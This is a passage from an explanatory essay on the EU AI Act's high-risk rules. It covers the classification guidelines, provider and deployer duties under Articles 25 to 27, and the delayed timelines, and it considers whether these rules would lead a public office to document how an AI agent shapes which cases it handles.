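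The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would place more of the responsibility on providers. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation.

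Under these rules, a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk category has a reason to describe its agent narrowly, and perhaps to build it that way. Article 25 adds another reason. A provider normally has to supply documents and technical access to a deployer that turns its system into a high-risk one, but it is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should change the system in that way. Narrow agents may well be safer, but they also tend to widen the gap between a and b, so a law designed to limit harm could increase steering. It is too early to know whether providers will respond like this.

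AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties would help the office catch wrongful rejections, but they don't require it to check what has happened to the rest of its work, and the required logs are a record of claims.

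Article 27 comes closer to what steering requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and keep the assessment up to date. They must describe the intended use, how often and for how long they will use the system, and whom it will affect. An office could easily add a page on outreach and review it whenever it updated the rest. But the duty concerns the effects of using the system, which never comes into contact with a family that has no file.

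For now, the office would have to do this voluntarily. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. For older systems intended for public authorities, the Commission's draft gives a deadline of 2 August 2030. An office that adopts an agent this winter could therefore run it for nine months or more, and perhaps over three years, before these rules require anyone to write down what it is for.
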